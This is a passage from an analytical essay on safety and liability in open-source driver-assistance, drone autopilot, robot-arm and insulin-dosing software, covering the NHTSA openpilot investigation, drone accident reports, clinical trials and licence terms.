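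The upstream project is best placed to find faults that many machines share, because it has the code, the test tools and, in comma.ai's case, recordings from users' cars. Faults that occur only in one combination of parts are harder to find. ArduPilot's developers can't try every frame with every motor and sensor. A vendor who sells a complete drone can test that one combination, but a drone whose parts come from six shops has no such vendor. There may be nobody who can see the fault before the first flight, and all the builder can do is keep that flight low and far from other people.

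Forks also make faults harder to trace. In sunnypilot's *reporting a bug*, the maintainers ask users to check their settings, look for help on Discord and search comma.ai's list of known issues before reporting a fault, since it may also exist in the original openpilot. This is reasonable because the maintainers have many reports to answer, but it leaves the owner to work out whether a fault comes from the settings, the fork or the upstream code. If other users on Discord suggest a workaround, comma.ai may never hear of the fault, and other owners may encounter it while driving.

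## What do crash records show about self-installed driver assistance?

On 21 September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices. NHTSA lists five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The crashes killed three people and injured 11.

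The crashes are worth investigating, especially because comma.ai warns that openpilot may not respond to stationary vehicles. But the public records don't establish who or what was controlling the cars, and they contain too little information to show whether driving with openpilot is safer or more dangerous than driving without it.

### The federal investigation

The case, PE26007, covers openpilot and the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. PE stands for preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation gathers information about a possible defect. The agency can then close the case or move to a fuller engineering analysis, and the process may end in a recall. NHTSA has not found that openpilot is defective.

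In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, a report for the news site Electrek, Lambert (2026) writes that the agency learned of the crashes from mandatory crash reports, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

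"On or engaged" covers two different situations. An engaged system is steering the car, controlling its speed or both. A device that is on but not engaged may only be recording while the driver or the carmaker's own system controls the car. NHTSA has not said publicly which crashes involved an engaged system.

comma.ai did not respond to a request for comment from the news site TechCrunch, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report. George Hotz, who founded comma.ai and stepped back from running it in 2022, did not respond either. The case had probably not moved to the next stage by mid-November: the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list, opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, include no engineering analysis of comma.ai's products.

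### The Louisiana crash

The best-documented of the five crashes happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, when a 2022 Toyota RAV4 with a comma.ai device hit a police car that had stopped on a highway. State police described what appears to be the same crash. They said the fully marked Gonzales Police Department car was empty in the left lane, with its emergency lights on, while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

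comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. IT之家 identifies it as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. This does not settle who or what caused the crash, because a fork usually keeps most of the original code. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from a Chinese motor-industry publication, makes the useful distinction here. If a feature that the fork author added caused the crash, responsibility may lie with that author. If the fault was in a perception model or safety module that the fork took over unchanged, the investigation could lead back to comma.ai.

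Both possibilities assume that the software was driving. Investigators would also have to establish:

- whether the assistance was engaged in the last seconds before the crash
- whether the device or Toyota's own cruise control was managing the speed
- which version of the fork was running, and whether its author or the owner had changed the driver monitoring
- whether the RAV4 still had working emergency braking, and whether it activated
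- what the driver was doing, and what warnings the device gave

Investigators could answer several of these questions with a recording from the device. openpilot uploads some driving data to comma.ai by default, but users can turn this off, and a fork author could change what the device records or where it sends the data.

An attentive driver would normally notice a marked police car with its lights flashing, so the driver probably bears some of the responsibility. The public accounts don't explain, however, why the RAV4 failed to stop. Nothing suggests that the two people who died installed the device or chose the software, and they could not brake from the back seat.

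### The other four crashes

In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord travelling at about 82 mph hit a vehicle ahead on a Missouri highway and caused serious injuries. Honda says, based on a police report and legal documents, that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.

If openpilot was engaged, this crash raises a harder question about driver monitoring than the Louisiana crash does. comma.ai says in *What is openpilot?* that the monitoring "alerts the driver when distracted or asleep". Somebody may have disabled it, it may have failed to recognise that the driver was asleep, or it may have worked as designed without waking the driver.

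The right response to an unanswered warning depends on the car. Openpilot can slow the car down if it controls both steering and speed. But where it only steers and the factory cruise control manages the speed, it may be able to do little more than warn the driver or stop steering, according to 汽车商业评论. Suddenly ending steering assistance at 80 mph while the driver is asleep could itself cause a crash.

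This division of control also affects who is responsible for failing to detect the vehicle ahead. If Honda's cruise control was managing the Accord's speed, Honda's system, not openpilot, should have braked for slower traffic. Rivian owners may face a similar uncertainty. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, mentions forum posts by early users who believed openpilot relied on Rivian's own radar to keep its distance, though he had not verified this for current versions.

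In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla with openpilot hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph (25 m/s). A driver who brakes hard on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², needs 39 metres to stop from that speed. Without braking, the car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so a driver who starts braking less than 1.6 seconds before reaching the stopped car cannot avoid the collision by braking alone.

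Lambert found these three crashes and a fourth in NHTSA's public data. The report on the fifth, number 30351-1807, was missing from the released files. The Louisiana crash was the only fatal one Lambert found, so the missing report presumably covers the other fatal crash, in which the third person died. Nobody outside the investigation can currently check whether that car ran openpilot or a fork, or who was controlling it.

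### "Hands free" and the small print

In its summary of the case, NHTSA cites comma.ai's marketing of "hands free driving for the car you already have", a 15-minute installation, and software that can "drive for hours without intervention". The company's product page, *meet comma four*, also reprints a customer's post about "sipping coffee while it handles the road like a champ".

The company also warns that drivers must stay alert, and it specifically mentions stationary vehicles in the same lane, which is almost exactly the situation in several of these crashes. Even in its marketing, the company tells people to watch the road, with the slogan "hands-off, eyes-on" on the product page.

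A system that drives for hours without needing help gives its driver little reason to keep watching, and a rare failure is most dangerous when the driver isn't watching. 汽车商业评论 argues that users come to trust openpilot faster than they learn its limits, and that driver monitoring can add to their false confidence because they expect a warning if their attention drifts. This seems plausible, but the article rightly adds that the available evidence doesn't show that overconfidence caused any of the five crashes.

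Carmakers have the same problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined two deadly crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia.

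The Philadelphia driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. NTSB investigators concluded that the driver failed to respond because of a combination of substance use, speeding and disengagement from driving, probably through phone use and overreliance on the system. They also found that at 45 mph, the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

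Hitting stationary vehicles is clearly not unique to self-installed systems, since Ford designed the whole car and installed BlueCruise at the factory. In a letter to the US transport secretary, NTSB (2026) listed insufficient federal oversight of partial driving automation among the safety issues. Self-installation mainly makes crashes harder to investigate.

### How crashes get into the record

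Much of the public data comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators that the agency names to report certain crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or more advanced automation. For Level 2, it covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the driver switched the system off by braking just before the collision.

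comma.ai has been on the list of named companies since 2021. There is no sign that NHTSA has ever added the author of a fork or a private owner. When a car running a fork crashes, the duty to report therefore falls on comma.ai, which may not know what the fork's author changed, or on the carmaker, which had no part in the installation.

NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for approval to collect reports for three more years. It said the changes were meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

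Reporting crashes is a real burden for companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objects that they have already spent heavily on finding and reporting crashes, and it considers NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year too low. But minor crashes can reveal a weakness before anyone dies. If openpilot fails to brake for a stopped car and the impact is too gentle to injure anyone or set off an airbag, the crash may now never be reported to NHTSA, although the same failure at a higher speed could be fatal.

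A bigger gap is that companies can only report crashes they know about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* uses the two BlueCruise crashes as an example. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash information. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

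If Ford can miss a fatal crash for a month, comma.ai can probably miss one for longer, because it has only a few dozen employees, its users can stop uploading data, and a badly damaged device may never upload its last drive. Police may also not recognise a small box on the windscreen as the system that was steering the car. The five crashes are therefore a minimum, and the total is unknown.

### Why the death rate proves little

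By comma.ai's count, cars with its devices had covered 414.6 million miles by October 2026. Dividing the three deaths by this distance gives:

3 deaths ÷ 414.6 million miles × 100 million ≈ 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles

The rate for all US traffic was about 1.2 in 2024. Small changes in what one counts completely change the result of this comparison, so it is not good evidence that driving with openpilot is 40 percent safer.

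The total probably includes manual driving. If openpilot's share is still the 56 percent that comma.ai once reported, the system has driven about 232 million miles. One could also exclude the Louisiana deaths because the car was reportedly running a fork:

| Deaths counted | Miles counted | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All three | All 414.6 million | 0.72 |
| All three | 56 percent, about 232 million | 1.29 |
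| One, without Louisiana | All 414.6 million | 0.24 |
| One, without Louisiana | 56 percent, about 232 million | 0.43 |

The highest of these rates is more than five times the lowest, and one is above the national average. None is clearly correct. The last two rows probably understate openpilot's death rate, because they exclude deaths in a car running a fork but may include miles that other people drove with forks. The second row assumes that the system was engaged in both fatal crashes, which NHTSA has not said.

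The miles and the crashes may also cover different periods. The miles go back to openpilot's early years, but the three crashes with known dates all happened between September 2025 and July 2026. If both fatal crashes happened in that period and the records miss older ones, they should be compared only with the miles driven in those months, which would make the rate considerably higher.

Two fatal crashes are also too few for a reliable rate. Even if comma.ai counted every mile correctly and NHTSA knew of every fatal crash, two in 414.6 million miles would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a roughly 30-fold range. This is a 95 percent confidence interval, which assumes that such crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate.

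Even a precise rate would not be comparable with the national one. People probably use openpilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The cars it supports are relatively modern, and many have emergency braking and better crash protection than the average car. The national figure also includes motorcyclists, drunk drivers and people in 20-year-old cars.

A fair comparison would need a complete count of crashes with and without openpilot, for the same kinds of car and driver on the same kinds of road. comma.ai could help by publishing the number of miles driven with openpilot engaged, broken down by road type, software version and fork. Until somebody makes this comparison, the 0.72 figure is not good evidence that openpilot is safe, nor are the five crashes good evidence that it is more dangerous than an unassisted driver.

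### What happens when drivers take over

Crash reports contain little information about the much more common cases when a driver takes over without incident. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 of these takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Software based on openpilot recorded them, sometimes while it was driving the car and sometimes while the factory system was. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the recordings, so the results describe Level 2 driving in general more than openpilot.

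The researchers reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver took over while staying in the lane or following another car. They left out takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights. To measure danger, they used the time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither vehicle changed speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

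This is less alarming than it sounds, because the time to collision can fall even during a successful takeover. Suppose a driver is 45 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 15 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. The driver takes over and slows by 3 m/s² relative to that vehicle. The gap stops shrinking after five seconds, with 7.5 metres left, but the time to collision drops to about 2.2 seconds before it rises again. People also tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse.

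The result still matters for responsibility because it shows that a driver who takes over does not make the car safe at once. Braking takes time and distance. comma.ai's requirement that the driver can always retake control immediately is necessary, but a driver can still retake control too late to avoid a crash.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that looked safety-critical. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match the video. This resembles the failure that NHTSA suspects in the five crashes, but the recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the carmaker's controller was at fault.

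The study includes only drivers who took over, so it leaves out drivers who were asleep, as the one in Missouri reportedly was. Whether the car can wake or replace such a driver depends on the driver monitoring.

### How well openpilot watches the driver

In *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared openpilot's driver monitoring with their own system. Their system monitors the road as well as the driver, so it can treat a glance at a phone at a red light differently from the same glance while the car is closing in on another vehicle.

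Fourteen people drove the same route in their own cars with each system. The devices looked identical, and the drivers did not know which was which. On a seven-point scale, they rated the new system's warnings 2.67 points higher than openpilot's for timeliness and 1.79 points higher for appropriateness. Some described openpilot's warnings as infrequent or late. They also rated the new system 1.17 points more annoying. Overall, seven drivers preferred the new system, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference.

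The researchers also tested their system on 509 recorded moments for which people had judged whether a warning was justified. For comparison, they trained a model to imitate the warnings that openpilot had given. They scored both by how often a moment that deserved a warning ranked above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Driving | New system | Imitation of openpilot's warnings |
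|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.725 | 0.563 |
| With assistance engaged | 0.664 | 0.746 |

The imitation of openpilot did better with assistance engaged, which is the situation most relevant to the crashes. This makes sense because comma.ai designed its monitoring for that situation. However, the result is based on only 32 moments when a warning was warranted, and the imitation may perform differently from the original.

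Neither test shows whether openpilot can stop a sleeping driver from crashing at 80 mph. The road study involved ordinary driving and did not ask anyone to be distracted. Its results suggest that openpilot might be improved by warning drivers earlier when the road ahead demands attention. But comma.ai would have to weigh this against the risk of annoying owners, who can install a fork with weaker warnings.

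## What is known about self-built drones, robots and medical devices?

Of the three, only home-built insulin dosing systems have been tested in a randomised trial, and the results were good. The evidence on drones consists of scattered accident reports that often omit the flight software used. There is almost no evidence on cheap robot arms.

### A model jet in Queensland

The most informative accident report on ArduPilot is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control during taxi, involving RF Designs Mephisto, remotely piloted aircraft* (2022). It describes a 35 kg jet that ran out of control on the ground in June 2020.

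The jet started as a large model aircraft. RF Designs, a company in Brisbane, added an extra fuel tank, stronger control parts and a Pixhawk 2 autopilot board running ArduPilot. A second company flew the jet for a client. These were professionals, but they combined a model aircraft with an open autopilot much as a hobbyist would.

After a jet had flown and landed automatically, its pilot wanted to switch to manual control and taxi back to the hangar. Only the top position of the three-position switch turned automatic mode off, and the pilot did not select it correctly, so ArduPilot stayed in the landing stage of its automatic flight. The pilot then pushed the throttle above 90 percent to get the jet rolling, which triggered a function for aborting a landing. This function set the engine to full power and overrode the pilot's attempts to slow down. The jet headed towards bystanders. The pilot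 considered grabbing it, then flicked the switch again, regained control and steered it away. It came to rest against the airfield fence with minor damage.

ArduPilot seems to have worked as its developers intended. In the air, its abort function lets a pilot climb away from a bad landing. The function became dangerous in combination with the switch, which the team had recently changed so that two positions instead of one kept automatic mode on. The change was meant to prevent pilots from accidentally switching out of automatic mode while the jet was out of sight, but it also made it easier to stay in that mode by mistake on the ground.

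The ATSB thinks the pilot was probably too tired to notice the signs that automatic mode was still on. It also criticises the hand controller, which could not shut down the engine immediately. The jet had an emergency system that cut the fuel, but only a colleague in the hangar could trigger it. The operator has since fitted two-position switches and an engine shut-off, and its crews now push the jet back to the hangar by hand.

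The Australian Transport Safety Bureau addresses its lessons to operators. ArduPilot's developers could perhaps help too, for example by disabling the abort function once an aircraft has slowed down on the runway, since a home builder may not know that the function exists.

### Drone shows in Orlando and Durham

The most serious injury in these reports happened at a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. A company called Sky Elements was flying 500 small drones over a lake when several collided. One hit a child in the face and chest.

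According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, a few drones had not accepted their launch data, and the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show but never sent the file with the final flight paths. The show's position was also off by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience, and the crew had set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Sky Elements proposed allowing more preparation time, training its pilots further and having a senior pilot confirm every step before a show. The child's mother sued the city and several companies, as News 6's *City of Orlando, several companies face lawsuit over holiday drone crash* (2025) reported.

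It is unclear whether the drones in this accident ran an open autopilot. They were UVify IFOs, which Dronecode, PX4's host, lists among products built with open source. But NTSB's preliminary report does not name the flight software, and PX4 is not the only option. The tutorial *Running a drone light show with ArduCopter and Skybrush* explains how to run a show on a modified version of ArduPilot. Either way, the errors that NTSB describes were mistakes in setting up the show, which can happen with any autopilot.

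Another IFO, one of 540 in a show in Durham, England, left its formation in March 2025. Vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, caused the software to calculate that the drone was sinking, so it applied more thrust. The drone climbed to 196 metres and crossed its geofence, and the motors cut out automatically. The geofence response worked, but the drone fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the organisers had kept clear of people, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2025).

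The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer all investigated and agreed on the cause, but a home builder can't count on such help.

### Does the Goodwood crash belong here?

In July 2019, the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg drone built by a small Australian company, crashed near Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. It contained hobbyist components, but the company had written the control software itself, so the crash is not evidence about the open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4. It does show that official approval can provide little assurance of safety when nobody inspects the machine.

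AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes a drone flight in which the pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off. The company had designed the drone to hold its last throttle setting if the radio link failed, and it began to climb. A colleague typed the kill switch command into a laptop, but nothing happened. The drone rose to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until the battery ran down. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

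The kill switch depended on loose jumper wires on a prototyping board, and its radio link was one-way, so the crew could not tell during the flight whether the switch was still connected. There was no flight recorder on board, so the AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had approved the flight without meeting the company or examining the drone. It relied on distance and a speed limit of 11 metres per second to protect the audience. An object dropped from the permitted height of 20 metres takes about two seconds to fall, so at the speed limit it would travel about 22 metres forward. But the drone reached 25 metres per second during the display, which would carry it about 50 metres, and the buffer zone on the audience's side was 45 metres wide. Even a kill switch that worked instantly might not have kept the drone inside the buffer.

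The company had also told the CAA that its aircraft had passed an assessment by the Australian regulator, but the regulator told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment. The AAIB issued 15 recommendations, 13 of them to the CAA, according to Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control*. The drone trade association ARPAS-UK reports in *CAA response to the Airspeeder Incident* that the CAA has since updated its audit process.

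The CAA's reviewers had noticed before the flight that the drone had no return-to-home function or geofence. The open autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 provide both for free. With a satellite receiver and careful configuration, an open autopilot would probably have been safer here than the company's own software.

### What the accident records leave out

Nobody can count the accidents involving open autopilots, because the databases don't consistently record the software. AAIB's tables of minor drone accidents, such as the one for August and September 2025 (AAIB, 2025), have columns for the date, aircraft type, location and a short description, but not for the autopilot or its version. AAIB warns that it cannot vouch for the accuracy of the information, which comes mostly from the pilot.

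The entry for a custom-built quadcopter in Derbyshire gives little detail. The drone lost power during a test in June 2025 and fell 30 to 40 metres, and its operator was looking into the reason. The NTSB's form does have a field for "Amateur Built", but it is blank in the Orlando report.

A reader who knows the software can sometimes recognize it from details in an accident report. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) describes a drone that changed flight modes without a command, dropped to the ground and burned. The error messages on the pilot's display included "runup not complete" and "potential thrust loss", which also appear in ArduPilot's code. In 2017, a 3DR Solo on an automatic survey flight hit a crane that was new to the site, according to AAIB (2018). The Solo was sold with a version of ArduPilot, but someone searching accident summaries for "ArduPilot" would miss this accident.

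This matters most when the software is at fault. *Software Coding*, from the British aviation safety charity CHIRP, describes a test of new flight software in April 2024. When the pilot selected automatic mode, the software commanded too much thrust, and the drone veered off and hit two parked aircraft. The software had been written to ignore the emergency stop on the pilot's main controller in automatic mode, and only the backup controller worked. This resembles the Queensland accident, where automatic mode also overrode the pilot. The developers would want to know if both accidents involved the same code, but CHIRP does not name the autopilot.

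When a system has a single manufacturer, it is at least clear who has to fix a fault. In 2016, a Lockheed Martin drone in Australia lost its radio link and should have returned and landed. A coding error made it hover instead, until a power connector overheated and failed after 11 minutes. Lockheed Martin traced the error and began redesigning the software, according to ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017).

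Most lost drones probably never reach an investigator. In research the CAA published in 2019, 26 percent of drone owners said they had lost one, and just over half of the losses resulted from battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure. The UK had more than 106,000 registered drone operators in August 2020, but the AAIB's March 2020 bulletin contained seven drone investigations.

Adding a field for the autopilot and its version would be an easy improvement, since ArduPilot and PX4 already write the version into their flight logs. This information still wouldn't establish who is to blame. AAIB (2026) states that its investigations are meant to prevent accidents and that it is inappropriate to use them to determine liability.

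### Deliberate harm

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The news site 404 Media reported in *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* (2025) that the drones used ArduPilot.

Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's founders, wrote online, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Jason Short, another early developer, wrote that he had only wanted to make flying robots and would never have predicted this. He also wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, which was probably an overestimate. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed.

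ArduPilot's stated purpose is to serve "the peaceful benefit of all", and its developers say they will not knowingly support weaponizing vehicles that run it. They can refuse to answer questions or accept code for that purpose, but they can't stop anyone from downloading the program, and an army can use it without their help.

Many people consider Ukraine's attack legitimate self-defence, so it is not a simple example of misuse. But the same code is available to people with much worse aims. Safety features such as geofences offer little protection against these people, because whoever builds the drone can switch those features off. I think most of the responsibility for a deliberate attack lies with the attacker.

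### Robot arms

No one seems to have published injury figures for the SO-101 or similar hobby robot arms, or a good study of how often an arm hits someone while a network trained with LeRobot controls it. Owners have no general duty to report an injury at home, and even a list of injuries would not give a rate without a count of the arms in use.

Serious injuries are probably rare because the arms are weak. The standard motors in an SO-101 produce a torque of roughly 1.9 newton metres. At 30 centimetres from the joint, that gives:

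force = 1.9 N·m ÷ 0.3 m ≈ 6 N

The force at the arm's tip is about the weight of a 650-gram object. That is well below the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work next to people, suggests as a limit for steady pressure on the face. The arm can still hurt someone, because a finger caught two centimetres from a joint could experience about 95 newtons, and low force doesn't protect people if the gripper is holding a knife or a cup of boiling water.

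A trained network may move the arm in unexpected ways when the scene differs from the owner's recordings. LeRobot has a setting that limits how far a joint can move in response to one command, but the owner has to know about it and turn it on.

Data on industrial robots are better because US employers must report deaths at work. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths, most of which occurred when a robot moving under its own power struck a worker. Industrial robots are much stronger than a desktop arm, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk at home. It may become more relevant if hobbyists start building larger robots.

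### Home-built insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may have a seizure, lose consciousness or die.

Many patients with diabetes already wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump but had to decide on the doses themselves. From about 2014, some of them wrote open-source programs to connect the two devices. Roughly every five minutes, the program takes a new glucose reading, predicts future levels from recent insulin and food, and adjusts the pump. Patients who install one of these programs are both the integrator and the operator of the system, and a malfunction can kill them.

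Burnside and colleagues (2022) tested such a system in the CREATE trial, which they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 44 of 97 children and adults in New Zealand to the open-source system. The other 53 used a sensor and pump without the automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, the researchers compared how much of the time each group's glucose was in the target range of 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre:

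| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor and pump only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the open-source group spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range than the other group (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), which is more than three extra hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

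This is strong evidence that the system controls glucose better, but weaker evidence about rare dangers. The open-source group contributed only about 20 person-years (44 people for 24 weeks), so even with zero events, the true rate could be as high as about 15 per 100 person-years. The participants also had support from a research team, which most people who set up a system at home don't have.

Lum and colleagues (2021) followed people who built their own systems, in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System*. Among 558 users of Loop, an iPhone app, the average share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent over six months. Users reported 18.7 severe hypoglycaemic events per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. There was no control group, and people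 who manage to build such a system may be unusually careful, so Loop probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

In May 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against using diabetes devices it had not authorised, including unauthorised combinations of parts. It cited one patient whose system used an unauthorised algorithm to convert the signal from an authorised sensor into glucose values. The system repeatedly gave incorrect insulin doses, and the patient needed medical treatment for an overdose. Like many drone faults, this one occurred at the interface between parts from different sources.

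In January 2023, the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop made by the non-profit Tidepool, for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. Tidepool therefore took on a manufacturer's duties, such as handling complaints and reporting injuries. The clearance does not cover versions that patients build themselves.

### Why insulin dosing was easier to test

The biggest advantage was that the outcome changes quickly and the device already measures it. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so 97 people were enough to show a clear difference within months.

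Fatal car crashes are far too rare for this. Suppose 97 people each drove at a typical American rate of 13,500 miles a year for 24 weeks:

97 × 13,500 miles × 24 ÷ 52 ≈ 604,000 miles

At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be on average one death in roughly 140 trials of this size. Researchers could instead measure hard braking or how long drivers look away from the road, but it is uncertain how well these predict deaths.

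Consent is also simpler with insulin-delivery systems because the risk fell mainly on the patient, and the participants or their parents could accept it. A driver who joins a trial of openpilot can't consent on behalf of people in nearby cars, and a drone pilot can't consent on behalf of people on the ground.

The trial also tested only one combination of program, pump and sensor. Similarly, a good result for openpilot in one car model, or for one self-built drone, might not apply to another car model or drone.

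Some useful trials would still be possible. For example, comma.ai could randomly give willing owners one of two versions of its driver monitoring, both at least as strict as the current one, and compare how long each group looks away from the road. Such a trial wouldn't show how many deaths openpilot causes or prevents, but it could improve the monitoring, and with so many devices in use, it might take only weeks.

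## Can licences and project rules make the user responsible?

Licences and project rules can make the user responsible only to a limited extent. comma.ai's terms put almost all the risk on whoever uses openpilot, and they may protect the company against some claims by owners. They can't take away the rights of a passenger or a stranger in another car, because neither agreed to the terms. comma.ai also sets rules for forks, but its usual penalties affect only people who want something from the company, such as use of its name or servers.

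### What the licences exclude

Open-source licences normally offer the code without any guarantee from its developers. The main projects use four licences:

| Licence | Projects | Warranty and liability | Written exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | openpilot | No warranty; authors not liable for any claim, "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise" | None |
| BSD (3-clause) | PX4 | The same, but negligence and strict liability appear by name | None |
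| Apache 2.0 | Autoware, Apollo, LeRobot, most of ROS 2 | No warranty; users must judge for themselves whether the software is suitable | Where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts |
| GPLv3 | ArduPilot | No warranty; the "entire risk" and the cost of repairs fall on the user | Where the law requires liability or the developer agreed to it in writing |

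The exceptions in Apache 2.0 and GPLv3 matter less than one might expect, because a national law that forbids a total exclusion of liability applies to the MIT and BSD licences too.

Apache 2.0 lets a company that sells robot arms with LeRobot charge for a warranty that the other contributors don't offer, but the company must cover any claims against them that result from that warranty. This seems fair, since volunteers shouldn't have to pay for a guarantee that somebody else sold.

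### openpilot's extra terms

comma.ai releases openpilot under the MIT licence and adds terms of its own. According to *openpilot Documentation*, every user must indemnify the company, which means covering its losses, for all claims and costs that result from that person's use of the software. The promise includes lawyers' fees. It also extends to comma.ai's directors, employees, stockholders and even its other customers. In capital letters, the company adds that openpilot is "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and "not a product". The same wording appears in a third party's copy of the project page *openpilot* that already names the comma four, so comma.ai seems to have kept these terms for its current device.

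These terms are hard to reconcile with how comma.ai sells the device. It advertises hands-free driving to ordinary car owners and offers a 30-day money-back trial. A subscription for $14 or $24 a month extends the device's warranty to as long as two years, but the software that steers the car has no warranty. For $500,000, comma.ai also offers to make openpilot work on a vehicle that is not yet in production. It promises a "fully working port" within 12 weeks, which is unusual for research software.

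A court may treat code as a product even if its developer says it isn't one. In December 2016, soon after comma.ai published its code, IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* reported several lawyers' views. Most thought that users would bear the risk. Lawrence Rosen, an open-source specialist, agreed with the company that the code was not a product. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation compared it to a set of instructions, which US free-speech law generally protects even when they describe something dangerous. Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he didn't know.

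Heather Meeker, a technology lawyer, said comma.ai could be liable despite the protection if it sold a product that included the software, or if it guaranteed to carmakers that the software worked. Its business today is closer to both than it was in 2016, although it still ships the device without the driving software. Meeker also pointed out that giving something away does not always avoid liability. For example, someone who hands out free lightbulbs in the street could be liable if the bulbs explode.

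### What the owner signed away

Suppose a fault in openpilot's neural network steers a car into the oncoming lane. The crash injures the owner at the wheel, a friend in the passenger seat and a stranger in the other car. All three want compensation from comma.ai.

The terms are most likely to be enforceable against the owner, who chose to install the software, but a court would first ask whether the owner agreed to them. A GitHub notice that the owner never opened is weak evidence of agreement, while pressing "accept" during setup is much stronger.

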